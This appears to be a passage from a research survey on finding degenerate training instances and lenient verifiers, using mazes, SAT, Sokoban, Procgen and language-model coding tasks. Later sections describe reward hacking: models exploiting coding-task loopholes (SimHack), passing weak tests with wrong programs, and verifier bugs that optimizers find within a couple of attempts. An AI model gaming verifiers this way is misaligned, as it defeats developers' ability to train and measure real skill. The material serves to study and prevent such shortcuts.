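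Reflection calls the reference check "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent may take a route that the reference solution never touches, so the company also ran live agents. It discarded tasks that a strong model never solved in a set number of attempts, and it built an adversarial agent that tried to earn full reward with an incomplete or incorrect solution. This agent is a much stronger test than a fixed baseline because it can search for shortcuts, starting from a list of known ones. But it looks for wrong solutions that pass, so it is better suited to finding lenient verifiers than tasks whose correct solution takes no skill.

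Guessing is a natural baseline for mathematics and science questions. Reflection removed questions with yes-or-no answers, questions with only a few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix, and questions whose answer is unusually common across the whole collection, such as 0, 1 or π. It also treated a question as defective if the model could answer it correctly without writing out any reasoning. This last test depends on the model, since a stronger one may do the reasoning without writing it out.

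### Solving instances exactly

A solver can check whether an instance has a solution and measure how much work the solution takes. The developer picks a quantity that should reflect the target skill, computes it for every instance, and rejects those below a threshold. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) generated mazes on a 32×32 grid with 12 to 24 square obstacles and redrew each maze until the player could reach the goal. A search that checks reachability can also return the shortest path with almost no extra computation. The developer can then use that path to compute the number of turns, or the ratio of path length to straight-line distance that Habitat's designers used.

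In logic problems, a solver's effort can indicate how hard an instance is. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) reports that on its 40-variable test set, the standard solver MiniSat averaged over a hundred forced deductions per formula and had to jump back several steps at once almost ten times. A policy that never reverses a choice would therefore fail on a typical formula, though some formulas may be much easier than the average.

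The measure used to detect degenerate instances has to match the skill the environment is meant to teach. A long winding corridor with no junctions has a long shortest path, but an agent can solve it by just following the corridor. If the skill is choosing a route, the number of junctions where a wrong choice leads to a dead end is a better measure than path length.

Even a good solver-based measure can miss shortcuts, because a solver looks for the best solution and a shortcut may use a worse one. For example, an agent that follows one wall can get through many mazes full of junctions by a route longer than the shortest path. If the reward doesn't depend on route length, those mazes are degenerate for an agent meant to plan, and the developer has to run a wall-following agent to identify them. Exact solving is also too slow for many tasks, and no solver exists for most coding or office tasks.

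### Removing part of an instance

If the target skill involves using some part of the instance, deleting that part should change the answer. Sampat and colleagues apply this idea in CLEVR_HYP, where they drop any question whose answer stays the same after the imagined change to the picture. The rule is easy to apply because a program computes both answers from a description of the scene.

If developers strictly apply the rule that the change must alter the answer, they create a new shortcut for yes-or-no questions. A system could answer for the picture as shown, reverse the answer and be right every time, without reading about the change. Three of the five question types in CLEVR_HYP have yes-or-no answers. The shortcut is much weaker for counting questions, because the original answer rules out only one number. Developers could avoid the problem by giving each yes-or-no question two different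 changes, one that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no".

Selsam and colleagues used pairs of this kind to train NeuroSAT, a neural network that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. They note that it is easy to create sets of formulas where crude statistics predict the answer perfectly, as the ratio of clauses to variables nearly does for large random formulas. To prevent this, they made the formulas in pairs:

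1. Start with an empty formula and add random clauses one at a time, checking with MiniSat after each.
2. Stop as soon as the formula has no solution. This is the unsatisfiable member of the pair.
3. Copy the formula and reverse one literal in its last clause. The copy is satisfiable.

The third step always works. Before the last clause was added, the formula had at least one solution. That solution must make every literal in the last clause false, or the formula would still be satisfiable. Reversing any one of those literals makes it true, so the old solution satisfies the changed clause.

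Both formulas in a pair have the same number of variables and clauses, so a policy that looks only at the ratio of clauses to variables gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. So does any policy that ignores the one literal reversed between them, out of about a thousand in a typical 40-variable formula. A general-purpose sequence network couldn't get above 50% even on its training formulas. NeuroSAT, whose design reflects the structure of formulas, reached 85% on new ones. Selsam and colleagues could also read a solution from NeuroSAT's internal activity for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, which is strong evidence that it had learned to search.

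Pairing forces an agent to look at the part that differs, but the agent may still handle that part without the intended skill. In a second experiment, each unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small built-in contradictions of three to nine clauses. Its partner contained the same clauses with one literal negated. The network trained on these pairs was right 100% of the time, apparently because it had memorized the three contradictions. Selsam and colleagues don't expect it to recognize any others.

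Deleting information can also be a useful check on written problems. Reflection had a model write university mathematics questions and required its solution to account for every stated premise, so that no condition went unused. This is weaker than deleting premises, because a solution can use a premise that a shorter solution would not need.

### Filtering with a trained agent

Guez and colleagues used trained agents to sort levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by difficulty. They trained a small network on ordinary generated levels until it solved about 95% of them. They then generated new levels and kept 500,000 that the network failed to solve in ten attempts as the "medium" set. For the "hard" set, they trained a larger network on ordinary and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then collected 3,332 medium levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

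This kind of filter can remove degenerate levels that handwritten baselines miss, because a network trained on a generator's levels is likely to learn whatever shortcuts work there, including ones the developer never noticed. However, it needs a lot of levels. If the network fails about 5% of them, the filter keeps at most one in twenty, so the medium set must have taken at least 10 million candidates.

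The filter removes levels the agent solves, whether they are degenerate or the agent planned well. The remaining levels are difficult for that particular agent. The best agents in the paper later solved 95% of the medium levels and 80% of the hard ones, so similar networks could solve most of the levels that the filtering networks failed to solve.

The filter also keeps every unsolvable level, because every agent fails those. The Sokoban generator avoids this by building each level backwards from a solved position, but most generators don't ensure that their levels can be solved. Suppose 1% of a generator's levels are unsolvable and the agent reliably solves 95% of the others. The filter keeps the unsolvable 1% and another 4.95% that the agent fails, so 17% of the filtered set is unsolvable. Filtering again with a second agent that solves 85% of the remaining solvable levels raises that share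 to 57%.

Comparing agents' results can also help detect degenerate instances. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a task may be impossible if agents consistently fail it even though it should be easy, and that agents may be using shortcuts if they succeed only on tasks that should be difficult. Reflection removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the reference answers to such questions are more likely to be wrong. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare tasks, drops any category in which every agent passes every task. Like the Sokoban filter, this rule can't distinguish tasks that agents have mastered from degenerate ones.

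### Fuzzing the verifier

When a baseline passes, either the instance was degenerate or the verifier accepted a wrong output. Verifier fuzzing helps to rule out the second explanation. The developer feeds the verifier outputs that are known to be wrong and counts how many it accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, sets out a procedure for doing this before training:

1. Choose some tasks with known answers.
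2. Write outputs that are wrong in specific ways, along with some correct ones. A wrong output might give two contradictory answers, call the right tool with the wrong values, or be a program that works only on the visible tests.
3. Run each output through the verifier and through a stricter one written for comparison.
4. Record both decisions, and examine every output that only the stricter verifier rejected.

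Ray tried this on verifiers with deliberate bugs, which accepted 83% of wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Because Ray planted the bugs, these figures don't show how common such bugs are, but they do show how quickly an optimizer could find them. When Ray drew outputs from a fixed pool and used only the verifier's reward as feedback, two attempts were enough to find a rewarded wrong answer in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls.

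The procedure also shows which repair helps most. In one series of tests, the buggy verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. The number fell to 26 when the verifier stopped accepting printed text as proof of success, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests.

Ray then tested math-verify, an existing open-source tool. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. These are errors only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter tool accepted all 40 correct outputs and none of the 60 wrong ones, but could read fewer of the formats. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls in its test, but it couldn't parse any of them. A developer therefore has to include correct outputs in several formats, or a verifier that rejects everything will get a perfect score. Reflection, which also started from math-verify, found that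 the tool missed correct answers in some common notations and accepted some wrong ones.

Fuzzing doesn't need a trained model, unlike isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks a model's output on a renamed copy of the task. Fuzzing finds only the kinds of error the developer thinks to write down. It can't find a degenerate instance in the strict sense, because the shortcut's output is correct on such an instance.

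### Auditing with a language model

A language model can read a task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests together and look for mismatches. Audits of generated tasks often reject a large share of them, but a rejection count doesn't show how often the auditor was right. Measuring that requires comparing the auditor's findings with a list of known defects.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for three tests of AI agents. The figures below count a finding only if it identified the same problem as the list. The auditor used Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may do better.

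| Test | Known defects | Defects the auditor found | Findings that matched a known defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 67% | 58% |
| BixBench | 24 | 63% | 50% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83% | 41% |

The last column is a lower bound on how often the auditor was right, because the lists are incomplete. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on Terminal-Bench tasks outside the maintainers' list and found 8 of them valid. The 83% for ScienceAgentBench is less impressive than it looks, because it partly measures how far two language-model auditors agree. Another automated auditor, BenchGuard, found the 12 known defects there, and the test's creators then confirmed them.

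Using several models helps find more defects. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built BenchGuard, report in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that five models together found 20 of the 24 BixBench defects, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Checking 50 tasks with all five cost under $15, or under 30 cents a task.

An auditor can also read records of agents attempting the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised coding test, used both approaches on 731 tasks. Reading the task files flagged 161 tasks, and judging failed runs from four agent setups flagged 54, only 15 of which were among the 161. The revision eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks, more than twice as many as the two audits had flagged together.

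Auditors tend to stop before they have found every fault. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), models audited agent records containing two planted errors. Depending on the model and setting, they reported exactly one error in 62% to 100% of cases and both in at most 33%. A developer who repairs the reported fault should therefore audit the task again.

These error rates are a poor measure of how common degenerate tasks are. The BixBench list, for example, consists of corrections to question wording and reference answers, where faults mostly make a good agent fail. The second audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked only at failures, so it could not flag a task that every agent passed too easily. To find degenerate tasks, an auditor has to read successful runs, as *HealthAgentBench* does by checking transcripts for unintended shortcuts.

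Reflection uses a more demanding audit for coding tasks. A model lists what the task requires before seeing the hidden tests or the reference solution. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write an incomplete solution that passes. Other people can run such a solution, which makes it much easier to trust than a model's opinion that a test looks weak.

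Strict audits also discard sound tasks. In another of Reflection's reviews, three model calls judge each of three criteria, and a single negative verdict rejects the task. If each call wrongly rejected a sound task 5% of the time, independently of the others, the nine calls would reject 37% of sound tasks. The real loss should be smaller, because calls to the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Reflection could accept either loss because it started with several million tasks and needed about one million.

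### How many instances to check

Some checks, such as reading transcripts, are too expensive to run on every instance, so developers check a random sample. If a fraction r of instances has a certain defect, the chance that n random instances contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

To have a 95% chance of finding a defect, a developer needs to check 59 instances if the defect affects 5% of instances, 299 if it affects 1%, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. If n instances contain no defects, the developer can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 instances.

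Both rules assume that the auditor notices every defect in the sampled instances. If the auditor notices only 62.5% of them, as in the BixBench comparison, a defect that affects 1% of instances will be noticed in only 0.625%, and the auditor must check 478 instances instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one. Finding no defects in 300 instances would then put the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.6% instead of 1%.

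The sample also has to come from the settings the developer will use. Flawed variables never appeared in the smallest constraint problems that Gent and colleagues tested but spoiled all of the largest. A developer who plans to vary instance size should take a separate sample at each size.

### A screening procedure, applied to small mazes

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, and to run any check before the ones that depend on it. The following example uses a generator small enough to examine completely. It makes 3×3 mazes in which the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. Each of the other seven squares is equally likely to be open or a wall, so there are 2⁷ = 128 equally likely layouts. The agent sees the whole maze and submits a route. The target skill is looking ahead to avoid dead ends.

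1. Test the verifier, because every later step relies on it. It should accept a correct route and reject an empty route, one that leaves the grid and one that passes through a wall. A verifier that looked only at the final square would accept "right, right, down, down" on all 128 layouts.
2. Solve every layout exactly. An open route exists in 51 of them, and walls seal off the goal in the other 77. The shortest route takes four moves in all 51, so its length says nothing about which mazes require looking ahead.
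3. Run baselines on the solvable layouts. One baseline moves right if the next square is open and otherwise moves down, without ever turning back. It solves 44 of the 51, or 86%.
4. Remove parts of the maze. With the walls hidden, a fixed route such as "right, right, down, down" still works on 16 of the 51 layouts. Hiding the goal changes nothing, because it is always in the same corner, so no layout tests whether an agent can find it.
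5. Train an agent, then study both the layouts it fails and the routes it takes on those it solves.
6. Have a person or a language model audit a random sample of what remains, with the sample size set by the 3/r rule.

Steps 3 and 4 already show that the developer should enlarge the grid, vary the goal's position and start again. A computer can check all of the about 8 million layouts of a 5×5 grid with fixed corners, but a 9×9 grid has far too many, so the developer has to sample them.

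The order of the steps matters. Suppose the trained agent in step 5 has learned to go right whenever it can, and the developer keeps only the layouts where it fails. If step 2 has already removed the unsolvable layouts, seven remain. Otherwise 84 remain, of which 77 have no solution.

Layouts selected because they are difficult for one agent can still be solved by a different shortcut. A mirror-image policy, which moves down if it can and otherwise right, solves all seven of those layouts, so an agent trained only on them could swap one habit for the other.

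Together, the two policies solve all 51 solvable layouts, so every one is degenerate by the working definition. This overstates the fault, because an agent has to look ahead to know which policy to follow. With enough blind baselines, at least one will solve any given maze. Developers should therefore report each baseline's score as well as the combined score. Here the best single score, 86%, is more useful than the combined one because an agent can reach it without looking ahead.

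### Shortcuts outside the tests

All of these methods can find only the shortcuts that their baselines or alterations can express. Suppose the code that draws the 3×3 mazes makes the squares on the solution route slightly lighter than the others. An agent that learns from the pictures could follow the lighter squares. The first four steps of the procedure would not reveal this, because they deal only with routes and the positions of the walls and the goal. A baseline that follows brightness would expose it, but a developer would have to suspect the problem before writing one.

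Even watching capable agents can fail to reveal a shortcut, because they may not use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks with open shortcuts in a test called AutoLab, and several agents had completed such tasks honestly. Their success showed that they had the skill, but other agents could still use the shortcuts. A trained agent may also miss a shortcut in one run and find it in another.

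In practice, developers add tests as they discover new shortcuts. Reflection found that some of its synthetic terminal tasks relied on the agent treating certain programs as black boxes, but nothing stopped the agent from reverse-engineering them. Reflection expanded its checks to cover such cases, and it removed tasks when new shortcuts turned up during training. The 3/n rule can't replace this monitoring because it only limits how often the tested shortcuts work. If 300 mazes pass every check, an untested shortcut could still work in any number of them.

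## Does filtering or reweighting instances stop agents from learning shortcuts?

Filtering or reweighting instances sometimes stops agents from learning shortcuts, depending on what the filter measures. Filters based on solve rates save computation by dropping instances that the agent always or never solves. But solve rates don't show whether the agent has learned a skill or a shortcut, and these filters may favour instances on which the agent is still learning a shortcut. Selecting levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible return works better. In one maze game, this prevented a shortcut even when only 1% of the generator's levels exposed it. No filter helps if the generator never makes an instance on which the shortcut fails.

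### Wasted attempts and bad lessons

Degenerate instances can harm training in two ways. While an agent is still learning, every reward it earns through a shortcut makes the shortcut more likely. Once it solves an instance every time, further attempts waste computation, whether it uses the shortcut or the intended skill.

Filtering out instances the agent has mastered avoids wasting training on them, but by then the agent has already learned the shortcut. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that has learned to run right solves nearly every level. Dropping the levels it always solves leaves the ones with more dangerous hazards, and those also have the coin at the right-hand end.

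### Why equal scores teach nothing

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares the rewards from several attempts at the same task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the advantage of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A negative advantage makes an attempt's choices less likely.

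If every attempt gets the same reward, rᵢ equals r̄, so the numerator and σ are both zero. The ratio is then undefined, and *TRCA* (2026) sets the advantage to zero. The task therefore has no effect on the reward-dependent part of the update. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), GRPO variants that change the baseline or leave out σ have the same problem, since any baseline computed from equal rewards cancels them. The model may still change a little. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that many versions add a term that pulls the model towards a reference model, and this term doesn't vanish.

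If a task has solve rate p and the model makes n attempts, the chance that all of them score the same is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is under 1% at a solve rate of 50% but 66% at a solve rate of 95%. At 95%, a developer would have to run about 190 tasks to get 64 useful ones, where the scores differ. A method called DAPO discards tasks whose attempts all score the same and samples replacements. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid the extra computation by predicting each task's difficulty before the model attempts it.

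Tasks that the model has nearly mastered cause a different problem. If a fraction m of the attempts pass, σ is √(m(1 − m)), so each pass has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each failure −√(m/(1 − m)). With seven passes and one failure, these are 0.38 and −2.65. If the one failure was a correct attempt that the verifier wrongly rejected, that attempt has the largest effect of the eight. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, warns that small verifier errors and skewed answer distributions can dominate the remaining learning signal near saturation. The model's developers therefore filtered the tasks again between training stages and removed those that the current model solved most often.

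Tasks that the model never solves also produce equal scores. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such tasks and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. This is weak evidence that unsolved tasks slow learning, because a weaker model would fail more tasks anyway.

### Selecting for learnability

A developer can also rank instances by how much their rewards vary. Suppose the reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then r² = r, so the average of r² is p and the variance is

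p − p² = p(1 − p).

This quantity is the instance's *learnability*. It is zero if the agent always or never succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues also interpret it as the product of p, the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p, the room for improvement.

Their method, Sampling for Learnability (2024), alternates between choosing levels and training on them. In a robot-navigation game, it works as follows:

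1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the current agent attempt them.
2. Estimate the agent's solve rate on each level and compute p(1 − p).
3. Keep the 100 levels with the highest values.
4. Train on those levels for 50 updates, then start again.

In maze experiments, half the training levels came from the selected set and half were new random levels. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that selection methods tend to work best with such a mixture. They also extend learnability to games with graded scores by using the variance of the agent's returns.

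Earlier methods tried to select levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Computing regret requires the best possible policy for each level, so these methods estimate it. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimates and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also edits stored levels at random to make new ones. Rutherford and colleagues checked which levels these methods had stored, with two common estimates of regret:

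| Levels | Mean solve rate | Median solve rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Replay, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The random levels had a mean solve rate of 0.69 but almost no learnability, so the agent must have solved most of them nearly every time and the rest almost never. The replay methods stored levels that were about as uninformative as random ones. Sampling for Learnability found the few levels that the agent solved only some of the time, and the agents it trained did better on their own worst levels.

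Rutherford and colleagues also tested a method that ranked levels by failure rate, 1 − p. It worked about as well as learnability when they gave it only solvable levels, but poorly when they included impossible ones, because it picked those. Learnability excludes impossible levels automatically, since their solve rate is zero. Matthews and colleagues, an overlapping team, used learnability in Kinetix for this reason, after finding in preliminary runs that replay and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization.

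### Why regret estimates favoured solved levels

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain why the two common regret estimates go wrong. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which an attempt goes better than the agent's critic predicted, but attempts at hard levels usually go worse than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the critic's predictions with the agent's best return on the level so far, which may be low if the level is hard. Both estimates correctly give unsolvable levels low scores, but for the same reason they favour levels the agent already solves.

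Their replacement, *maximised negative advantage*, compares the agent's best prospects during an attempt, as judged by the critic, with the actual outcome. A level scores highly if the agent gets close to the goal and then wanders off. But the critic can be too optimistic, so an unsolvable maze might also score highly. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. This removes unsolvable levels without a solver, but it also removes solvable ones that the agent hasn't yet solved.

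The new estimate was tried on mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can reach the goal without the key, so these levels are degenerate if the agent is meant to learn to use it. All the test mazes required the key. Replay did very poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one.

Sampling for Learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses only the final outcome of an attempt. Its learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's solve rate, may also contribute. A key maze that the agent solves 5% of the time scores 0.0475, while an ordinary maze that it solves half the time scores 0.25. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring mazes will favor the ordinary maze, even though only the key maze trains the missing skill.

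A trained generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it produced the best results. Training with it took about four times as long as training with the replay methods.

### A half-learned shortcut

Learnability, p(1 − p), depends only on the agent's success rate p, so an instance that the agent solves half the time through a partly learned shortcut gets the maximum score. Suppose a generator puts the cheese in the corner in 80% of its mazes, and a filter samples mazes in proportion to their learnability. The table shows how the filter changes the mixture at different points in training.

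| Agent | Solve rate, cheese in corner | Solve rate, cheese elsewhere | Share of selected mazes with cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-learned habit of going to the corner | 50% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Habit fully learned, still finds other cheese by luck | 99% | 5% | 55% |
| Habit fully learned, never leaves the corner | 99% | 0% | 0% |

While the agent is learning the shortcut, the filter cuts the share of mazes that could correct it from 20% to under 5%. In the corner game, domain randomization needed a share of about 10%. Once the agent has mastered the shortcut, the filter favours the corrective mazes, but only if the agent sometimes solves them.

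CoinRun agents sometimes succeed by luck. In the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent reached the moved coin 59% of the time, giving a learnability of 0.24, compared with 0.02 for a level it solves 98% of the time. If 2% of the levels had a moved coin and all levels within each group were equally hard, sampling by learnability would raise the moved-coin share of sampled levels to about 20%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the agent is likely to reach the coin nearly every time on some levels and almost never on others.

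These are calculations rather than experimental results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied whether selecting for learnability prevents agents from learning proxy goals.

Solve rates are also a poor guide to what a model will learn. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) trained a small language model for 20 passes through 2,048 maths tasks. The model improved steadily on some tasks but stalled or got worse on others that had similar solve rates at the start. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that p(1 − p) doesn't measure whether tasks are new or varied, so developers need separate checks for those.

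A simple precaution is to run baseline policies before selecting by learnability, as Kinetix does with its do-nothing policy.

### Training against an adversary

Regret differs between degenerate and distinguishing levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that picks levels to maximize regret will therefore give the mouse more and more mazes with the cheese elsewhere, until it learns to look for the cheese. The developer doesn't have to know that the mouse was heading for the corner. Mazes with sealed-off cheese have zero regret, because no policy can do better, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

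Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this kind of training. Its objective is *minimax expected regret*, which means finding the policy with the lowest regret on whichever mixture of levels is worst for it. Theorem 2 states that if training reaches a policy within ε of the minimum, that policy's average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same set. The proof takes three steps:

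1. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy could play every level optimally. Its regret would be zero everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels.
3. The levels that the agent meets after training are one such mixture, so its regret there is also at most ε.

Theorem 1 shows that ordinary training lacks this guarantee, because levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare, and losses on them barely lower the average. An adversary could choose only those levels, so the losses of a policy that follows the proxy would count in full.

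The guarantee depends on how low training brings the worst-case regret, and an ε of 0.01 is much harder to reach in the worst case than on average. An agent that solves 98% of CoinRun levels and reliably fails the rest has a worst-case regret close to 1, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about it. The proof also assumes that the level set contains distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound weakens in proportion to how far it falls short.

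Another difficulty is that hidden information can keep an agent's regret high however well it plays. Monette and colleagues give the example of a level where the agent can't get a return above 0.7 out of 1, so its regret never falls below 0.3. An adversary may keep choosing such a level after the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

### Regret in the maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based training in the same three maze games they had used for domain randomization. They trained agents with a version of prioritized level replay and ACCEL, each with two ways of estimating regret. One subtracts the agent's recent average return on a level from its highest return on that level. The other uses a program that solves the maze to find the true best return, which would be impractical in most environments.

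In "cheese in the corner", all the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the exact solver did well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. In most settings the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts.

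Differences in setting could explain why these results may seem to conflict with Rutherford and colleagues' finding that regret estimates select solved levels. Here, the mouse sees the whole maze, and both estimates use the returns it actually earned. Rutherford and colleagues attribute their poor estimates to a critic that had to evaluate levels from a limited view. Regret-based selection therefore seems to depend heavily on how well a developer can measure regret.

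In "Keys and chests", ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when regret was estimated poorly, from past returns. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an exploring agent rarely earns a high return there. The best return on record therefore stays low, which makes the estimated regret small even when the true regret is large. This error affected ACCEL more than replay, perhaps because ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it wrongly selects.

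Every method except ACCEL with the exact solver also failed in some games when distinguishing levels were rare enough. Replay can store only levels that the generator has produced, and if 0.001% of those are distinguishing, the generator makes one per 100,000 levels on average. The edits in ACCEL's main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL learned the true goal even though the generator made no distinguishing levels and all of them came from edits.

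### What filters throw away

An easy level may be useless to a trained agent but important to a beginner. In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, Tan, Wang and Wang trained agents on nine Procgen games without selecting levels and tracked progress separately for different settings, such as the number of platforms to climb. The agents learned the easy settings first and then harder ones, even though most of their experience came from hard settings for much of training.

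The researchers then left groups of settings out of training. Removing one group stalled learning in CoinRun, Heist and Ninja. Removing other groups raised scores in CoinRun, Heist and Climber, possibly because those settings were too hard for the agents to learn much from.

The game Leaper shows how degenerate levels can help. The agent must cross roads and rivers, and the standard levels have zero, one, two or three lanes of each. A level with no lanes only requires walking to the top, so it is degenerate if the target skill is dodging traffic. Yet these levels provided most of the learning signal early in training.

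Adding six combinations with unequal numbers of road and river lanes to the original four also helped. The learning signal began to shift towards the hardest levels after about 2 million steps. With the original four alone, it still wasn't concentrated there after 25 million. Using all 16 combinations helped less than using ten. Tan and colleagues didn't test for shortcuts, so it's unclear how many degenerate levels an agent can safely train on before it needs harder ones.

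Filters can also permanently discard hard tasks. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) examines a way of training agents for the survival game Craftax that derives new tasks from high-scoring earlier ones, with learnability as part of the score. Tasks that the agent passed when it first trained on them became eligible to produce new tasks 58% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those it failed. The paper's method therefore adjusts task difficulty and reconsiders old tasks.

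Developers of language-model tasks often keep only the tasks that an existing model can solve. For *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated terminal tasks and had OpenAI's o3 attempt each one 16 times. They kept the 3,255 tasks that it solved at least once and discarded the rest, about half of the candidates. They acknowledge that this removes broken tasks but also excludes any beyond o3's ability. The filter also discards some sound tasks that o3 can solve, since o3 has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts at a task it solves 5% of the time.

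The filter doesn't remove tasks that are too easy, and o3 succeeded on every attempt at about half of the tasks that remained. Some of these may require real skill, but a task with a leaked answer would also pass the filter. If the discarded half of the original tasks contained no degenerate ones, the filter doubled the share of degenerate tasks in the collection.

Training on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on the human-made Terminal-Bench 2.0. Habits that work only on the generated tasks could explain part of the difference. But Terminal-Bench is also much harder and covers specialized subjects such as cryptanalysis, so the scores alone don't show that the model learned shortcuts.

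### Reordering tasks and removing bad runs

Developers can also keep all the tasks but change their order. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when models learn to exploit loopholes in coding tasks. They defined onset as the first training step where at least half of the attempts use the loophole. They collected data from 325 training runs and built a simulator that learns from a few runs of a small model and predicts onset for other training plans. For eight new plans with a larger model, its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3% on average.

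The simulator found an order for the same tasks that let training run 96.6% longer before exploitation began. Going from easy to hard tasks made exploitation worse, although game agents tend to learn in that order. The simulator can also identify the tasks that contribute most to exploitation. Reordering only delayed the exploit, since the loophole was still there. These loopholes are verifier faults, so the result may not carry over to degenerate instances.

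Whether agents learn a shortcut also seems to depend on how many tasks it works on. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that training suppresses exploits that work on few prompts and amplifies those that work on many. Similarly, training game agents on more levels stops them memorizing routes but doesn't stop them running to the end of every CoinRun level. A filter might therefore not have to remove every instance on which a shortcut works, as long as few enough remain.

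Filtering works well when a developer can recognize the shortcut. In the number-puzzle experiment, Khalifa and colleagues removed every run that used a shortcut before fine-tuning. They then trained with reinforcement learning as before, and the shortcut rate stayed near zero throughout. Filtering required a reliable check of each run, but only once. Penalizing shortcuts during reinforcement learning also helped, and the benefit carried over to other coding tasks. For one model, a larger penalty reduced the shortcut rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

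Removing the bad runs left the loophole in the puzzle. Some models had found it without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on clean examples doesn't keep every model from using it.

### Changing the verifier

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much a stricter verifier helps. Zhang trained two groups of copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance and repeated the design with two other models.

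The original tests inflated rewards during training by about 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the models trained with stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with a likely upper limit of 0.75 points on their advantage. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward under the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged nearly half clearly wrong. These errors didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model had already made the same ones.

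In Helff and colleagues' study, by contrast, replacing the verifier clearly affected whether a model learned to list trains instead of finding a rule. One likely reason is that a list passes on every train task, while the wrong programs in Zhang's study were mostly specific to one task. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. This explanation fits the finding that training amplifies exploits that work on many prompts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, based on 58 studies of verifier errors, that the pattern of errors matters more than their frequency.

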